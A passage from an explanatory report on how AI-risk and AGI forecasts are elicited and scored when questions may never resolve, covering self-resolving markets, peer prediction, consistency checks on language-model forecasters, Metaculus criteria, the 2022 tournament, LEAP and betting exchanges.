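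r ln(q / q₀) + (1 − r) ln((1 − q) / (1 − q₀))

For example, a trader who raises a forecast from 30% to 40% earns 0.07 if the final forecast is 50% and loses 0.02 if it is 30%. Suppose the market has a 2% chance of closing after each forecast, and the last five traders get the flat fee. The market will then last for 50 traders on average, and each trader's payment will have a 90% chance of depending on her forecast.

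Each trader is scored against the final forecast, and the traders who come in between prevent manipulation. Two people who agree on 90% get a better log score against each other than two who agree on 50%, with penalties of 0.33 and 0.69. If the very next trader's forecast set her payment, a trader might exaggerate her evidence to make that person more certain. When enough others with their own evidence trade in between, exaggerating is no longer profitable. She would instead be tempted to stay close to what everyone believed at the start if the final trader couldn't see her forecast at all.

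Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is then each trader's best strategy if the others are honest, under these assumptions:

- Traders are perfectly rational, care only about their expected payment, and know this about each other.
- They all held the same beliefs before seeing their own evidence.
- Each trader's forecast reveals exactly what evidence she has.
- Once the true outcome is given, one trader's evidence says nothing about another's.
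- Every trader has at least a minimum amount of evidence, and nobody's evidence is overwhelming.

Forecasters of AI risk clearly don't start from the same beliefs, and they read many of the same papers, so their evidence isn't independent. The last assumption is even less realistic for distant events. If each of 100 traders has independent evidence that points the right way 60% of the time, their combined evidence will typically favor the right answer by about 3,000 to 1. Asking more people in 2026 can't make anyone that sure whether humanity will survive until 2100, because most of the relevant evidence doesn't exist yet.

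Theorists make most of these assumptions about ordinary markets too. But an ordinary market eventually pays out on what happened, so traders who shared a mistake lose money, whereas in a self-resolving market they can all profit.

The design discourages traders from coordinating by all repeating the opening forecast, because nobody would then improve on it or earn more than the flat fee. Traders could still agree to swap the meanings of "yes" and "no" without losing money, though this seems unlikely in practice.

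Srinivasan and colleagues had not tested their market on people. Lehmann describes two experiments with simpler markets that paid out at the closing price. In one, participants estimated the share of black balls in an urn, and the self-resolving market was as accurate as an ordinary one. But very few participants passed a test on the rules, so they may not have noticed how the two markets differed. The other experiment had only 78 participants. Its self-resolving markets did slightly worse than the ordinary market, and no better than chance on yes-or-no questions.

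### Forecasting a future forecast

An organizer can also ask forecasters to predict what a panel's or a market's forecast will be in a few years. Astral Codex Ten describes a hypothetical chain of markets on whether the US economy will be larger than China's in 2100. Traders in each market would bet on the price of another market five years later, and only those in the market that opened in 2095 would bet on the actual result. Traders would never have to wait more than five years for their money. Someone who thought the right price was 52% instead of 50% could also bet that the next market would be above 50%, which might pay much more than waiting decades for a small gain.

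The method relies on the fact that a rational person's expected future forecast equals her forecast today. If she expects it to rise on average, she already has a reason to raise it. The earlier forecaster, who gave extinction a 5% chance by 2100, saw a 20% chance that the shutdown of a power-seeking AI system would raise her forecast to 15% by 2030, and otherwise expected it to fall to 2.5%. Weighted by their probabilities, these forecasts average 5%, so she can reveal her belief about 2100 by answering a question that resolves in 2030.

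However, the organizer has to ask for the average. The most likely forecast in 2030 and the median are both 2.5%, so a scoring rule that rewards medians would halve her reported risk. A squared penalty avoids this because it rewards reporting the average.

The catastrophe could also come before the panel meets. Suppose one of her five percentage points of risk falls before 2030. The panel will meet only if humanity survives until then, and in those futures her forecast will average 4/99, or about 4%. A reader has to add the early risk back to get her forecast for the whole period.

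The more serious difficulty is that the future forecasters may be different people. Today's forecast equals the expected future forecast only if the future forecasters start from the same beliefs as today's and know at least as much. A sceptic who expects a panel of worried experts in 2030 should predict their view, even if she disagrees with it. In a long chain of five-year markets, a popular mistake could last through many links, and people who bet against it would lose money each time.

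### When everyone agrees on the wrong answer

All these methods can push people towards what everybody already believes. Suppose a well-known estimate is that pandemics will kill 100 million people this century. A forecaster's own research suggests 200 million, and she considers the two equally reliable, so her best estimate is 150 million. She expects other people's research to average 150 million too. But they have also read the well-known estimate, so she expects their best estimates to average 125 million. If they report honestly, she can get closer to their forecasts by reporting less than she believes.

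But the others will reason the same way. If everyone cares equally about being right and about matching the others, they will settle on a rule under which she reports 133 million. If they care only about matching, she should report 100 million, and her research is wasted. Karger and colleagues use a model to show that reciprocal scoring rewards honesty, but the model avoids this problem by assuming that people have no shared starting point.

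For the same reason, this kind of scoring penalizes knowledge that few people have. Suppose an employee of an AI company has seen an unreleased system and gives general AI a 60% chance of arriving by 2030. She thinks there is a 10% chance that the other group has found out about the system and will also give a median of 60%. Otherwise, she expects its median to be 30%. If the penalty is the squared difference between her report and the group's median, her best report is 33%.

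Karger and colleagues reply that organizers should use large teams that share information. If each of 50 people independently has a 10% chance of discovering a fact, the whole team has only a 0.5% chance of missing it. This works well for a fact published in an obscure language, but it doesn't help much with real secrets. If each person has a 1% chance of finding out, the team misses the fact 61% of the time.

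They have other replies to concerns about bias, laziness and cheating. Forecasters with strong records have less reason to expect bias from each other. Organizers can also require visible contributions to discussions, keep the teams anonymous and use more than two teams. Astral Codex Ten points out that good forecasters also have to know that the others are good, because a skilled forecaster who expects poor answers from the others will do best by predicting those answers.

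A good track record doesn't help if skilled people disagree about the question itself. If an organizer had scored the AI sceptics and the worried participants in the earlier project against each other's forecasts, the sceptics would have scored best by reporting a risk of about 20%, the worried group's median, and the worried group by reporting about 0.12%, the sceptics' median. If the organizer had instead split them all into two groups at random, each group's median would have depended mostly on which side happened to have a majority in it.

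Someone can predict other people's forecasts well and still be wrong about the world. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that in the 2022 existential-risk tournament, people who best predicted others' forecasts gave lower risks of extinction, but people with typical views may simply find it easier to guess others' forecasts.

The experiments show that people can game such rewards, but also that the rewards can make them work harder. In a 2014 study that Lehmann describes, participants who repeatedly played a simple peer-prediction game soon learned to coordinate on false reports that paid more. A group that received a fixed payment was more honest. This is strong evidence that people will sometimes game the rewards, but the game made cheating unusually easy. Honesty also took no effort, which favored the group on fixed pay.

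In another experiment, participants had to guess which of two boxes an experimenter had chosen, and could draw a marble from it as a clue if they first did some unpaid work. People betting on other participants' answers did more of this work than people with no incentive, but less than people betting on the true answer. Extra work led to better guesses. This setup is closer to long-range forecasting, where the main problem may be getting people to think hard about a question that nobody will ever score.

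Lehmann concludes that there is too little evidence to recommend any of these methods yet. He also argues that they should be compared with simply asking people what they think, because scoring against the truth isn't possible. By that standard, the results of Karger and colleagues are encouraging, at least for questions where people expect the comparison group to be close to the truth.

### Checking one forecaster's answers for contradictions

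A consistency check involves asking a single person or program several related questions and looking for answers that can't all be right. If a forecaster gives general AI a 40% chance of arriving by 2040 and a 30% chance by 2050, at least one answer is wrong, and we can tell without waiting until 2040.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, measure a contradiction by the profit that someone could make from it without risk. If a forecaster gives two rival candidates a 60% chance each and will bet at those odds, a trader can sell her both bets for a total of $1.20 and pay out at most $1. For a question and its opposite, with probabilities p and q that should add up to 100%, their measure is

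−2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

This measure is zero when the two answers add up to 100%. Answers of 50% and 60% give 0.01, which is the threshold for a failure. The measure is stricter near 0% and 100%, so a forecaster who gives extinction 1% and survival 94% gets 0.02, although her answers are only five points short of 100%.

They ran ten kinds of check on language models and compared the results with the models' accuracy on questions that had since resolved. A correlation of 1 would mean that the least consistent models were always the least accurate, in exact proportion:

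| Check | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| The chance of A, times the chance of B given A, equals the chance of both | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| "Yes" and "no" add up to 100% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| If A implies B, then A is no more likely than B | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| All ten checks together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

Consistency on conditional questions correlated well with accuracy. The check that applies most directly to dates is that an event can't be more likely to happen by 2040 than by 2050. This check was much less informative, and it would also miss many bad forecasts, such as the ordinary forecasters' answers about the Assad regime, which barely changed when the period doubled.

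Some of the correlation between consistency and accuracy arises because more capable models are generally better at most tasks. A model's error rate on a general knowledge test also predicted its forecasting accuracy, with correlations of 0.55 and 0.38. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted one model's answers to remove contradictions, it became more consistent on the checks they had used but not reliably more accurate.

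*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) explains why such corrections can fail. If the true chances of general AI in the example were 40% by 2040 and 60% by 2050, moving both answers to 35% would remove the contradiction and improve the second forecast, but it would make the first forecast, which was correct, wrong. The paper suggests using the model's reasons for each answer to decide which one to change.

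Newer models are more consistent, though by how much depends on the model and the test. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports that most models already handle related questions correctly, such as those about several outcomes of which only one can happen. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) found contradictions when it tested 15 models on stock prices. GPT-OSS-120B, one of the 15, answered 14 related questions in each of 100 cases, and a trader could have used its answers to make a guaranteed profit averaging 0.2% of the money staked, which is small but too large to come from rounding.

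*Latent Coherence* (2026) found that when two frontier models' answers for separate scenarios had to add up to an overall probability, they did so to within about two percentage points on average. Other models had contradictions that remained after rewording. Within every model, inconsistent answers had two to five times the error of consistent ones. A contradiction is therefore a useful warning that an answer may be wrong, even if resolving the contradiction doesn't correct the answer.

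Paleka and colleagues published 3,000 checks on long-range questions that resolve by the end of 2028. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) used such questions to test a small model they had trained on about 50,000 questions with known answers, mostly from news articles. Training reduced the contradictions in the model's long-range forecasts by 44% on the profit measure and 19% on a statistical one. It also made the model more accurate on questions about the summer of 2025. So learning from outcomes can improve consistency, even though forcing consistency doesn't reliably improve accuracy. No one can tell whether the long-range forecasts also became more accurate until those questions resolve.

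Forecasts can also contradict each other over time. If a forecaster starts at probability p and updates rationally, her squared changes should sum to p(1 − p) on average by the time the question resolves. From 5%, that is 0.0475. Each move from 5% to 15% or back adds 0.01, so someone who makes one such move a year exceeds the expected total within five years. One such case could be bad luck, but the same pattern across many questions would show that she overreacts to news. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites evidence that language models also break the rule that expected future beliefs should equal present ones, and that training can reduce the problem.

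Consistency checks can't show that forecasts are right, however many are run. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) gives the example of a program that always gives each answer to a three-option question a probability of one third. It passes every check without any information about which answer is correct. Someone who picks a yearly risk of extinction at random and calculates all her other answers from it would pass too. A forecaster who gives extinction from AI a 0.38% chance by 2100 and one who gives it 3% can both be consistent, so a reader can't use these checks to decide which of them to believe.

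## How AI-risk forecasting projects handle questions that may never resolve

Organizers who want forecasts of general AI or of an AI catastrophe must choose among these imperfect methods now. Metaculus writes detailed criteria and keeps some questions open for almost 180 years. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys chosen experts and checks their forecasts early where it can. Betting exchanges prefer short deadlines and easily observed events.

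### Metaculus' criteria for general AI

Anthony's question about the first "weakly general" AI system opened in January 2020 and closes on 1 January 2200. It asks for a single system that can do four things:

- Pass a Turing test, in which judges chat with a machine and a person and try to tell which is which. The test must be hard enough to have won the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a former contest for chatbots.
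- Score at least 90% on Winograd schemas, sentences in which only common sense shows what a pronoun refers to.
- Match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam, using images of the pages and having trained on fewer than ten such exams.
- Learn the 1984 Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen alone and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

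The question about the first "general" system is harder. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a play-money market on the same question, reproduces the criteria:

- Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges actively try to unmask the machine.
- Control a robot that assembles a detailed model of a Ferrari, or something equivalent, from written instructions.
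- Score at least 75% on every subject and 90% on average in a large multiple-choice test of academic knowledge.
- Solve at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt.

In both cases one system has to do everything. Developers can't connect four specialized programs and call the result general.

The general AI question resolves when the first of three things happens: someone demonstrates all four abilities, the developers state confidently and credibly that their system has them, or a committee decides by majority vote. The committee is the question's author and two AI experts he picks. Because a developer's statement can resolve the question, forecasters are partly predicting what companies will say. The committee can resolve the question if nobody runs the tests, but the question stays open until December 2199 and the criteria don't say who replaces the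 author.

Metaculus rewards forecasters with points, but they earn few of them on a question this long because each day after an early resolution counts as zero. If the general AI question resolves at its current median, it will have been open for about ten of its 179 years. A forecaster who took part from the first day would then get 5.7% of the points she would have earned by being equally accurate for all 179 years. Someone who joins in December 2026 would get about 2%. Counting the remaining days as zero keeps the score proper, but it gives forecasters little reason to answer this question beyond interest or reputation.

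### How the medians have moved

The median for weakly general AI moved a long way in the first few years. According to the Lifeboat Foundation's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* (2023), it stood at January 2026 in July 2023, about 25 years earlier than in early 2020. It has since drifted later:

| Forecast made in | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | About 2051 | Not yet open |
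| July 2023 | January 2026 | – |
| February 2025 | – | April 2030 |
| July 2025 | May 2027 | – |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| June 2026 | June 2028 | – |
| July 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

The July 2026 medians were still on Metaculus in late October, when neither question had resolved. They may therefore be several months old.

If the hazard is constant, the median date stays equally far ahead for as long as the event doesn't happen, so a median that keeps moving later is not in itself a sign of bad forecasting. In July 2023 the crowd's median date for the weakly general system was two and a half years away. Three years later it was 13 months away, so the crowd did become more confident that the system was close.

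The shorter swings are harder to explain. According to Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) and a later copy of the site, the median date for general AI shifted later by three years between February and October 2025, then earlier by more than two and a half years. On the weaker question, the median in June 2026 was almost ten months later than the one from July. News about AI may justify some of these changes, but the crowd also changes as new people join, and nobody can yet say which median was best.

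A grader can score some of the older forecasts provisionally. In July 2023, the crowd gave weakly general AI a 50% chance of arriving before January 2026. If no system had met the criteria by then, the crowd's censored log penalty was 0.69. A forecaster who had said 20% would have received 0.22, and the difference amounts to a likelihood ratio of 1.6 to 1 in her favor. In July 2025, the forecast on Anthony's question gave a 25% chance of arrival before 28 December of that year, which also passed with the question open.

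A question may still be open after a system has met its criteria. The general AI question resolves to the date when someone first publicly describes the successful system and its abilities, even if the judges recognize it later. Judges ruling in 2028 could in principle set the date in 2026 and reverse the provisional scores.

### Can anyone still run the tests?

The Loebner Prize was last held in 2019, without judges, and then discontinued. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* used archived pages to reconstruct the older format, which the resolution criteria probably refer to. In that format, four judges each questioned four pairs of one bot and one human, for 25 minutes per pair. To win silver, a bot had to fool half of the judges.

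Under that rule, even a bot indistinguishable from a person would fail almost a third of the time. Each of the four judges would have to guess, and the chance that at least two guessed wrong, and the bot passed, would be 11/16, or 69%. The Metaculus criterion requires the system to pass "reliably", which a single contest of this size could not establish.

Metaculus has had to rule on the missing prize at least once, when it resolved *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* as "Ambiguous". Only five people had forecast that question. Another Metaculus question, *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?*, drew 791 people, whose combined forecast was 60%. In December 2024 it was closed and waiting for a resolution.

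The question on weakly general AI allows a similar test in place of the prize, which leads to arguments about which tests are similar enough. Blockchain.News' *Weak AGI Criteria Debate* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who studies AI, listed three of the four criteria as apparently met, leaving only the Atari game: the Turing test by GPT-4.5, the Winograd schemas by GPT-3 and the SAT by GPT-4. However, these are three different models, and a single model must meet all the criteria for the question to resolve. Later models can presumably do what earlier ones did, but someone has to demonstrate it.

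Each of the three could also be disputed. Metaculus' administrators have said they read the Loebner criterion as an adversarial test with reasonably well-informed judges, which rules out short chats with members of the public. The SAT criterion limits how many past exams a system may have trained on, and AI companies rarely publish enough about their training data to confirm this. Some critics add that a judge could identify any mainstream chatbot by asking how to make a chemical weapon, because the chatbot would refuse. The question resolves only if someone builds a system without such refusals, which companies could do but may have no reason to.

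The deeper complaint is that the criteria don't match what people mean by general AI. The tasks are short, so a system could pass all of them and still be unable to do a job that takes weeks. It is also unclear whether people are forecasting the criteria or their own idea of AGI. Defenders reply that regular users know to look for differences between a question's wording and its intent. We can't reliably tell from the forecasts who is right. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* resolves once the general AI question does, based on whether the market's creator feels comfortable calling the winning system AGI. In April 2026 it stood at 76%, but only seven people had traded.

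Metaculus' response has been to add better questions and leave the old ones running. Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) requires at least half of the judges to rate the AI as more human than at least 20% of the human contestants, who have to try to stop it from passing. In October 2025 the forecast was May 2029, about a year and a half later than the median for weakly general AI at the time. That order makes sense if forecasters consider the Loebner test easier. The new question runs until 2100 and still needs someone to organize a long and expensive test that the site's administrators judge to be well designed.

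### Questions that start after AGI

Metaculus also asks what the world will be like five years after AGI. These are conditional questions without a date, since the five years begin only when AGI does. The latest forecasts on Metaculus include:

| Five years after AGI | Forecast | Middle half of the distribution | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans are extinct | 1% | – | 168 |
| Biological human population | 8.79 billion | 8.4 to 9.28 billion | 41 |
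| Yearly growth of the world economy | 7.4% | 3.4% to 11.6% | 35 |
| Share of the US population in work | 39.7% | 17.7% to 55.6% | 28 |
| Someone has uploaded a human mind | 4.5% | – | 85 |

The crowd expects an economy unlike today's and gives extinction a very small chance. The groups are small and may overlap little, so the rows may not describe one consistent scenario.

All of these questions depend on someone deciding whether and when AGI has arrived. A dispute over that date would delay their resolution or change their answers. Another question is how many months will pass between weakly general AI and the first superintelligent system, and the median forecast is 28. If the question about weakly general AI stays open because nobody has tested a system on an Atari game, the count can't begin, however capable AI becomes.

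A forecaster who cared only about her score would answer zero on the extinction question and others like it. The crowd's forecast is 1%, so at least some people evidently report a risk without being rewarded for it. This doesn't show whether they report all of the risk they believe in.

Metaculus also hosts a question series based on the results of the institute's conditional-tree study, which began in August 2024 and ends in July 2100. The series contains the question about AI reducing humanity below 5,000 people, four of the indicators that the study found most informative, and four conditional pairs. In each pair, forecasters estimate the risk of extinction if an indicator happens and if it doesn't. The indicators will give forecasters some feedback decades before 2100. When an indicator resolves, the site can void the half of the pair whose condition wasn't met, but the other half stays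 open until the end of the century. Readers can use the series to compare the public's view of the indicators with that of the study's participants, but the link between the indicators and extinction remains untested, as it was in the study.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

For its tournament in the summer and autumn of 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute recruited participants rather than relying on whoever visited a website. They were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and other threats.

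The tournament had four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them within their own group of experts or superforecasters, then worked in teams that mixed the two groups, and finally read another team's work. The organizers wanted to know whether good arguments would bring the two groups' forecasts closer together, which is why "persuasion" is in the name. They encouraged participants both to forecast accurately and to write explanations that would improve other people's forecasts.

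On questions that would resolve soon, the organizers could reward accuracy. On distant questions, they asked participants for their own forecasts and for predictions of the others' forecasts, and based the reward on how accurate those predictions were. A participant could therefore give an unusual forecast and still earn the reward, provided she knew it was unusual. But the money gave her no direct reason to think hard about her own forecast, and the published estimates of extinction risk come from participants' own forecasts.

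In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, the institute's research director gives the main results to the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez. A catastrophe here means the death of at least 10% of the world's population within five years:

| By 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
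| Human extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% |

The experts' estimate is about twice the superforecasters' for a catastrophe, six times for extinction, and about eight times for extinction from AI. For more extreme outcomes, the relative disagreement between the groups is larger and there are fewer past cases to learn from. Karger says that nobody knows how to elicit forecasts of such unlikely events, and that all the numbers could be too high or too low.

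He defends publishing the experts' and superforecasters' estimates on the grounds that policymakers already rely on unstated ones. Someone who argues for a law on AI must think the risk is large enough to matter, but rarely gives a figure. With the published estimates, that person can at least explain why hers is higher or lower. This is a reasonable defense of the survey as a record of opinion, and it doesn't depend on either group being right.

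Critics said that the tournament's participants hadn't engaged seriously enough with each other's arguments. Karger responds by pointing to the institute's later project, in which AI sceptics and worried experts barely converged despite long discussion. He accepts that somebody can always ask for more effort, but sees no evidence that 1,000 hours would have brought agreement. His response is fairly strong for disagreement about AI, but weaker for the tournament's other subjects, which participants in the later project didn't discuss at comparable length.

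Another criticism is that officials have little use for a number from a group of strangers. Karger partly agrees. He thinks officials will find it easier to trust analysts who can explain the mechanisms behind a decision than a figure without reasons, and that people's judgments about geopolitics have less proven value than, say, weather forecasts.

Tournament participants also forecast a version of Metaculus' general AI question whose criteria include the two-hour Turing test. This version has the same weakness as the original, since forecasters could not be paid for accuracy until somebody ran the test.

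### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

Karger compares his plans with the surveys in which economists have forecast inflation and growth since the 1960s. Repeating the questions lets readers see how opinions change and, eventually, whose were better. The institute now does this for AI. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry, superforecasters and the general public. The project, known as LEAP, launched publicly in November 2025 with 339 experts, and the institute planned to run it for three years.

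LEAP includes both questions that resolve in months and ones that may take most of a century. In the eighth wave, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts to forecast the length of software tasks that AI could complete with 80% success by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert would need. The best model at the start of the survey managed 1.5 hours, and the median expert forecast 3.4 hours. Three days before the survey closed, the research group METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes, which was most of the way to the median forecast with about eight months of the year left.

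The same wave repeated a question from the summer of 2025 about AI's importance by 2040. The question used a ten-point scale on which credit cards are a 7, electricity an 8 and agriculture a 9. Among 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Because the wording and the people were the same, these increases are much better evidence of real changes of opinion than a comparison of two separate surveys would be, though they don't show that the new opinions are more accurate.

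The wave's question about AGI resolves by the panel's verdict on whether AGI exists. Superforecasters and experts both gave a median probability of 80%, but the superforecasters' median year if it happens, 2047, was slightly earlier. The design avoids Metaculus' outdated tests because panelists can apply the definition to AI as it is at the time. But the panel lasts only three years, so for it to vote in 2047, the institute would have to keep it going or replace its members for decades, and the new members might have a different idea of what counts as AGI.

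### Catastrophe forecasts under two scenarios

The ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, dealt with catastrophes. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), panelists forecast an AI catastrophe on the tournament's 10% definition under two assumptions about progress by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The first two rows below come from that report. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the overall figures in the last row:

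| Median expert | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Overall | 0.3% | 2% | – |

The experts' answers are surprisingly consistent. If progress could only be slow or rapid, an overall risk of 0.3% by 2030 would imply a 24% chance of rapid progress, and a risk of 2% by 2050 would imply 25%. This check is rough, because progress could also fall in between and the median answers may come from different people.

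The institute summarizes the difference as a roughly fivefold increase in risk, which is correct for 2050 and 2100, but the increase for 2030 is more than twelvefold. Slowing AI down might not cut the risk by the same factor, because a world with rapid progress may differ from a slow one in other ways too. However, panelists commented that rapid progress would raise the risk by giving governments and society less time to adapt.

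The scenarios have one clear advantage over a single forecast for 2100, because by the end of 2030 people should know roughly which one came closer to what happened. Readers can then discard the other row, although the remaining forecast will still be untested.

The ninth wave also asked about a much smaller disaster, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% chance and the median superforecaster 70%, while the public gave 35%. Experts and superforecasters thought that if it happens, there is an even chance it will happen by 2035, which puts the experts' overall chance by then at about 31%. Such a question could resolve while the forecasters are still working, and experts and the public disagree enough that the outcome would support one group's forecast over the other's. As usual, though, the cause could be hard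 to establish. Panelists thought the most likely routes were errors in critical infrastructure and cyberattacks, and in either case people could argue for years about how much of the damage AI caused.

On another question, the median panelist gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to two of its models. The institute ruled that this didn't count because the models had already been released. This follows from the criteria, but a forecaster who foresaw this kind of intervention gets no credit for it.

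### Criticism of LEAP

The most serious mistake came at the launch of LEAP, when the Forecasting Research Institute asked panelists to predict how the panel itself would later judge AI progress, and its report presented the answers as if they were ordinary probabilities. Suppose a question asks what share of a panel will say that progress was rapid. One person thinks there is a 20% chance that everyone will say so and an 80% chance that nobody will. Another is sure that exactly a fifth of the panel will. Both answer 20%, but the second sees no chance of a majority. After readers objected, the institute corrected both its report and the announcement, according to comments on *Introducing LEAP*. The correction fixed how the results were described, but forecasts of a panel's verdict, including those about AGI, still need careful reading.

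The institute's fifth wave asked when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, the institute's own test of forecasting skill. Good Judgment, which employs superforecasters, objected to the institute's February 2026 summary of the results. Its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) argued that superforecasters were less "bullish" than the institute's blog post suggested, and that the full report was more careful. In November 2026, Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, and gave ForecastBench as one example.

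The press has been harsher about accuracy. *A tournament tried to test how well experts could forecast AI progress* (2025) said of the 2022 participants, "They were all wrong." The institute's leaders concede that typical experts and superforecasters have often underestimated progress on AI tests. They think this is worth documenting, and they are using LEAP to identify people with better records on AI. They also say they have found fewer experts than they expected who predict a rapid transformation, so they plan to recruit more. Until they do, LEAP can't fully test that view against the others.

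### Forecasts by AI models

Asking 339 experts for new estimates every week is impractical, because people get tired. In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched a dashboard on which several leading AI models forecast catastrophes instead. According to the institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), each model searches the web, reads sources and submits probabilities with a short explanation every week. The models also forecast how the risks would change if AI progressed faster or slower than expected.

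The case for believing the dashboard's models rests on their accuracy on ordinary questions, and as with superforecasters, that accuracy may not carry over to other kinds of questions. Alexander, who had talked to people at the institute, lists as an open problem whether the models' skill extends to conditional questions. A forecast of a catastrophe in 2100 is even less like the questions anyone has tested the models on.

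Weekly forecasts allow an early check for overreaction to news. If a rational model starts at 2%, the squared weekly changes in its forecast should total about 0.0196 on average. A model that moved its forecast by one percentage point every week would exceed that total in less than four years.

### AGI contracts on betting exchanges

On Manifold, the person who creates a market usually decides how it resolves. Manifold's version of Metaculus' general AI question uses the same criteria but ends in 2100. It had 23 traders and showed an expected year of 2036. This average isn't directly comparable with Metaculus' median of 2030, because a small chance of a very late date makes an average later but barely changes a median.

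Manifold's *AGI When?* is much more popular, with about 1,100 traders. It resolves to the year in which an AI system exists that could pass a high-quality adversarial Turing test, and its range ends in 2050. It refers traders to two sets of proposed criteria for the details, one from Metaculus and one from a bet between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor. Manifold displayed an expected year of 2038 in March 2026 and 2046 two months later.

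An eight-year swing is large here. If the figure is an average in which 2050 is the latest possible date, an expected year of 2038 allows up to a 60% chance of AGI by 2030, while 2046 allows at most 20%. Metaculus' forecasts moved to earlier dates over roughly the same months, so news about AI is an unlikely explanation. It seems more likely that a few traders moved the price and others saw too little profit in moving it back.

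People can still dispute a question's wording when its deadline is short. Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* required industry experts to agree that it had happened. One trader bet against it because of *Montezuma's Revenge* and the requirement for a unified system, apparently assuming that Metaculus' criteria applied. Another refused to bet because they considered industry experts biased.

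Kalshi and Polymarket have offered contracts on the easier-to-check question of whether OpenAI will announce by a given date that it has achieved AGI. Kalshi settles its contracts itself under published rules. On Polymarket, somebody proposes an answer, and if others dispute it, holders of a cryptocurrency token can vote on it. Either procedure should usually establish whether a company made an announcement.

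The contract's outcome then depends on the company's behavior as well as its technology, much as the outcome of a question settled by judges depends partly on what the judges say. A company may have commercial or legal reasons to make such an announcement early, late or never. Metaculus used similar wording when it asked whether OpenAI would claim, within 30 days of releasing GPT-5, that the model was AGI. The question resolved "no" on schedule, so its 121 forecasters were scored promptly but learned little about when AGI will arrive.

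These are the main designs side by side:

| Project | Form of question | Reward | Earliest feedback | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, general AI | Date distribution up to 2199 | Points, few if it resolves early | When someone recognizes a system | Nobody may run the tests |
| Metaculus, after AGI | Conditional on AGI | Points | Five years after AGI | No score after extinction or without AGI |
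| Metaculus, conditional trees | Indicators and conditional pairs | Points | Mostly 2030 or later | Link from indicators to extinction |
| 2022 tournament | Probabilities for several dates | Accuracy on near questions, predicting others on distant ones | First accuracy results in 2025 | Near accuracy says little about extinction |
| LEAP | Repeated surveys, some with scenarios | Mainly a public record of accuracy | Within months | Panel may not exist when distant questions fall due |
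| AIRO | Weekly forecasts by AI models | None | Consistency over time | Skill on rare and distant events |
| Manifold | Expected year, or yes/no by a deadline | Play money | Price changes at once | Vague criteria and large swings |
| Kalshi and Polymarket | Announcement by a deadline | Real money | Price changes at once, payment by the deadline | An announcement is not the same as AGI |
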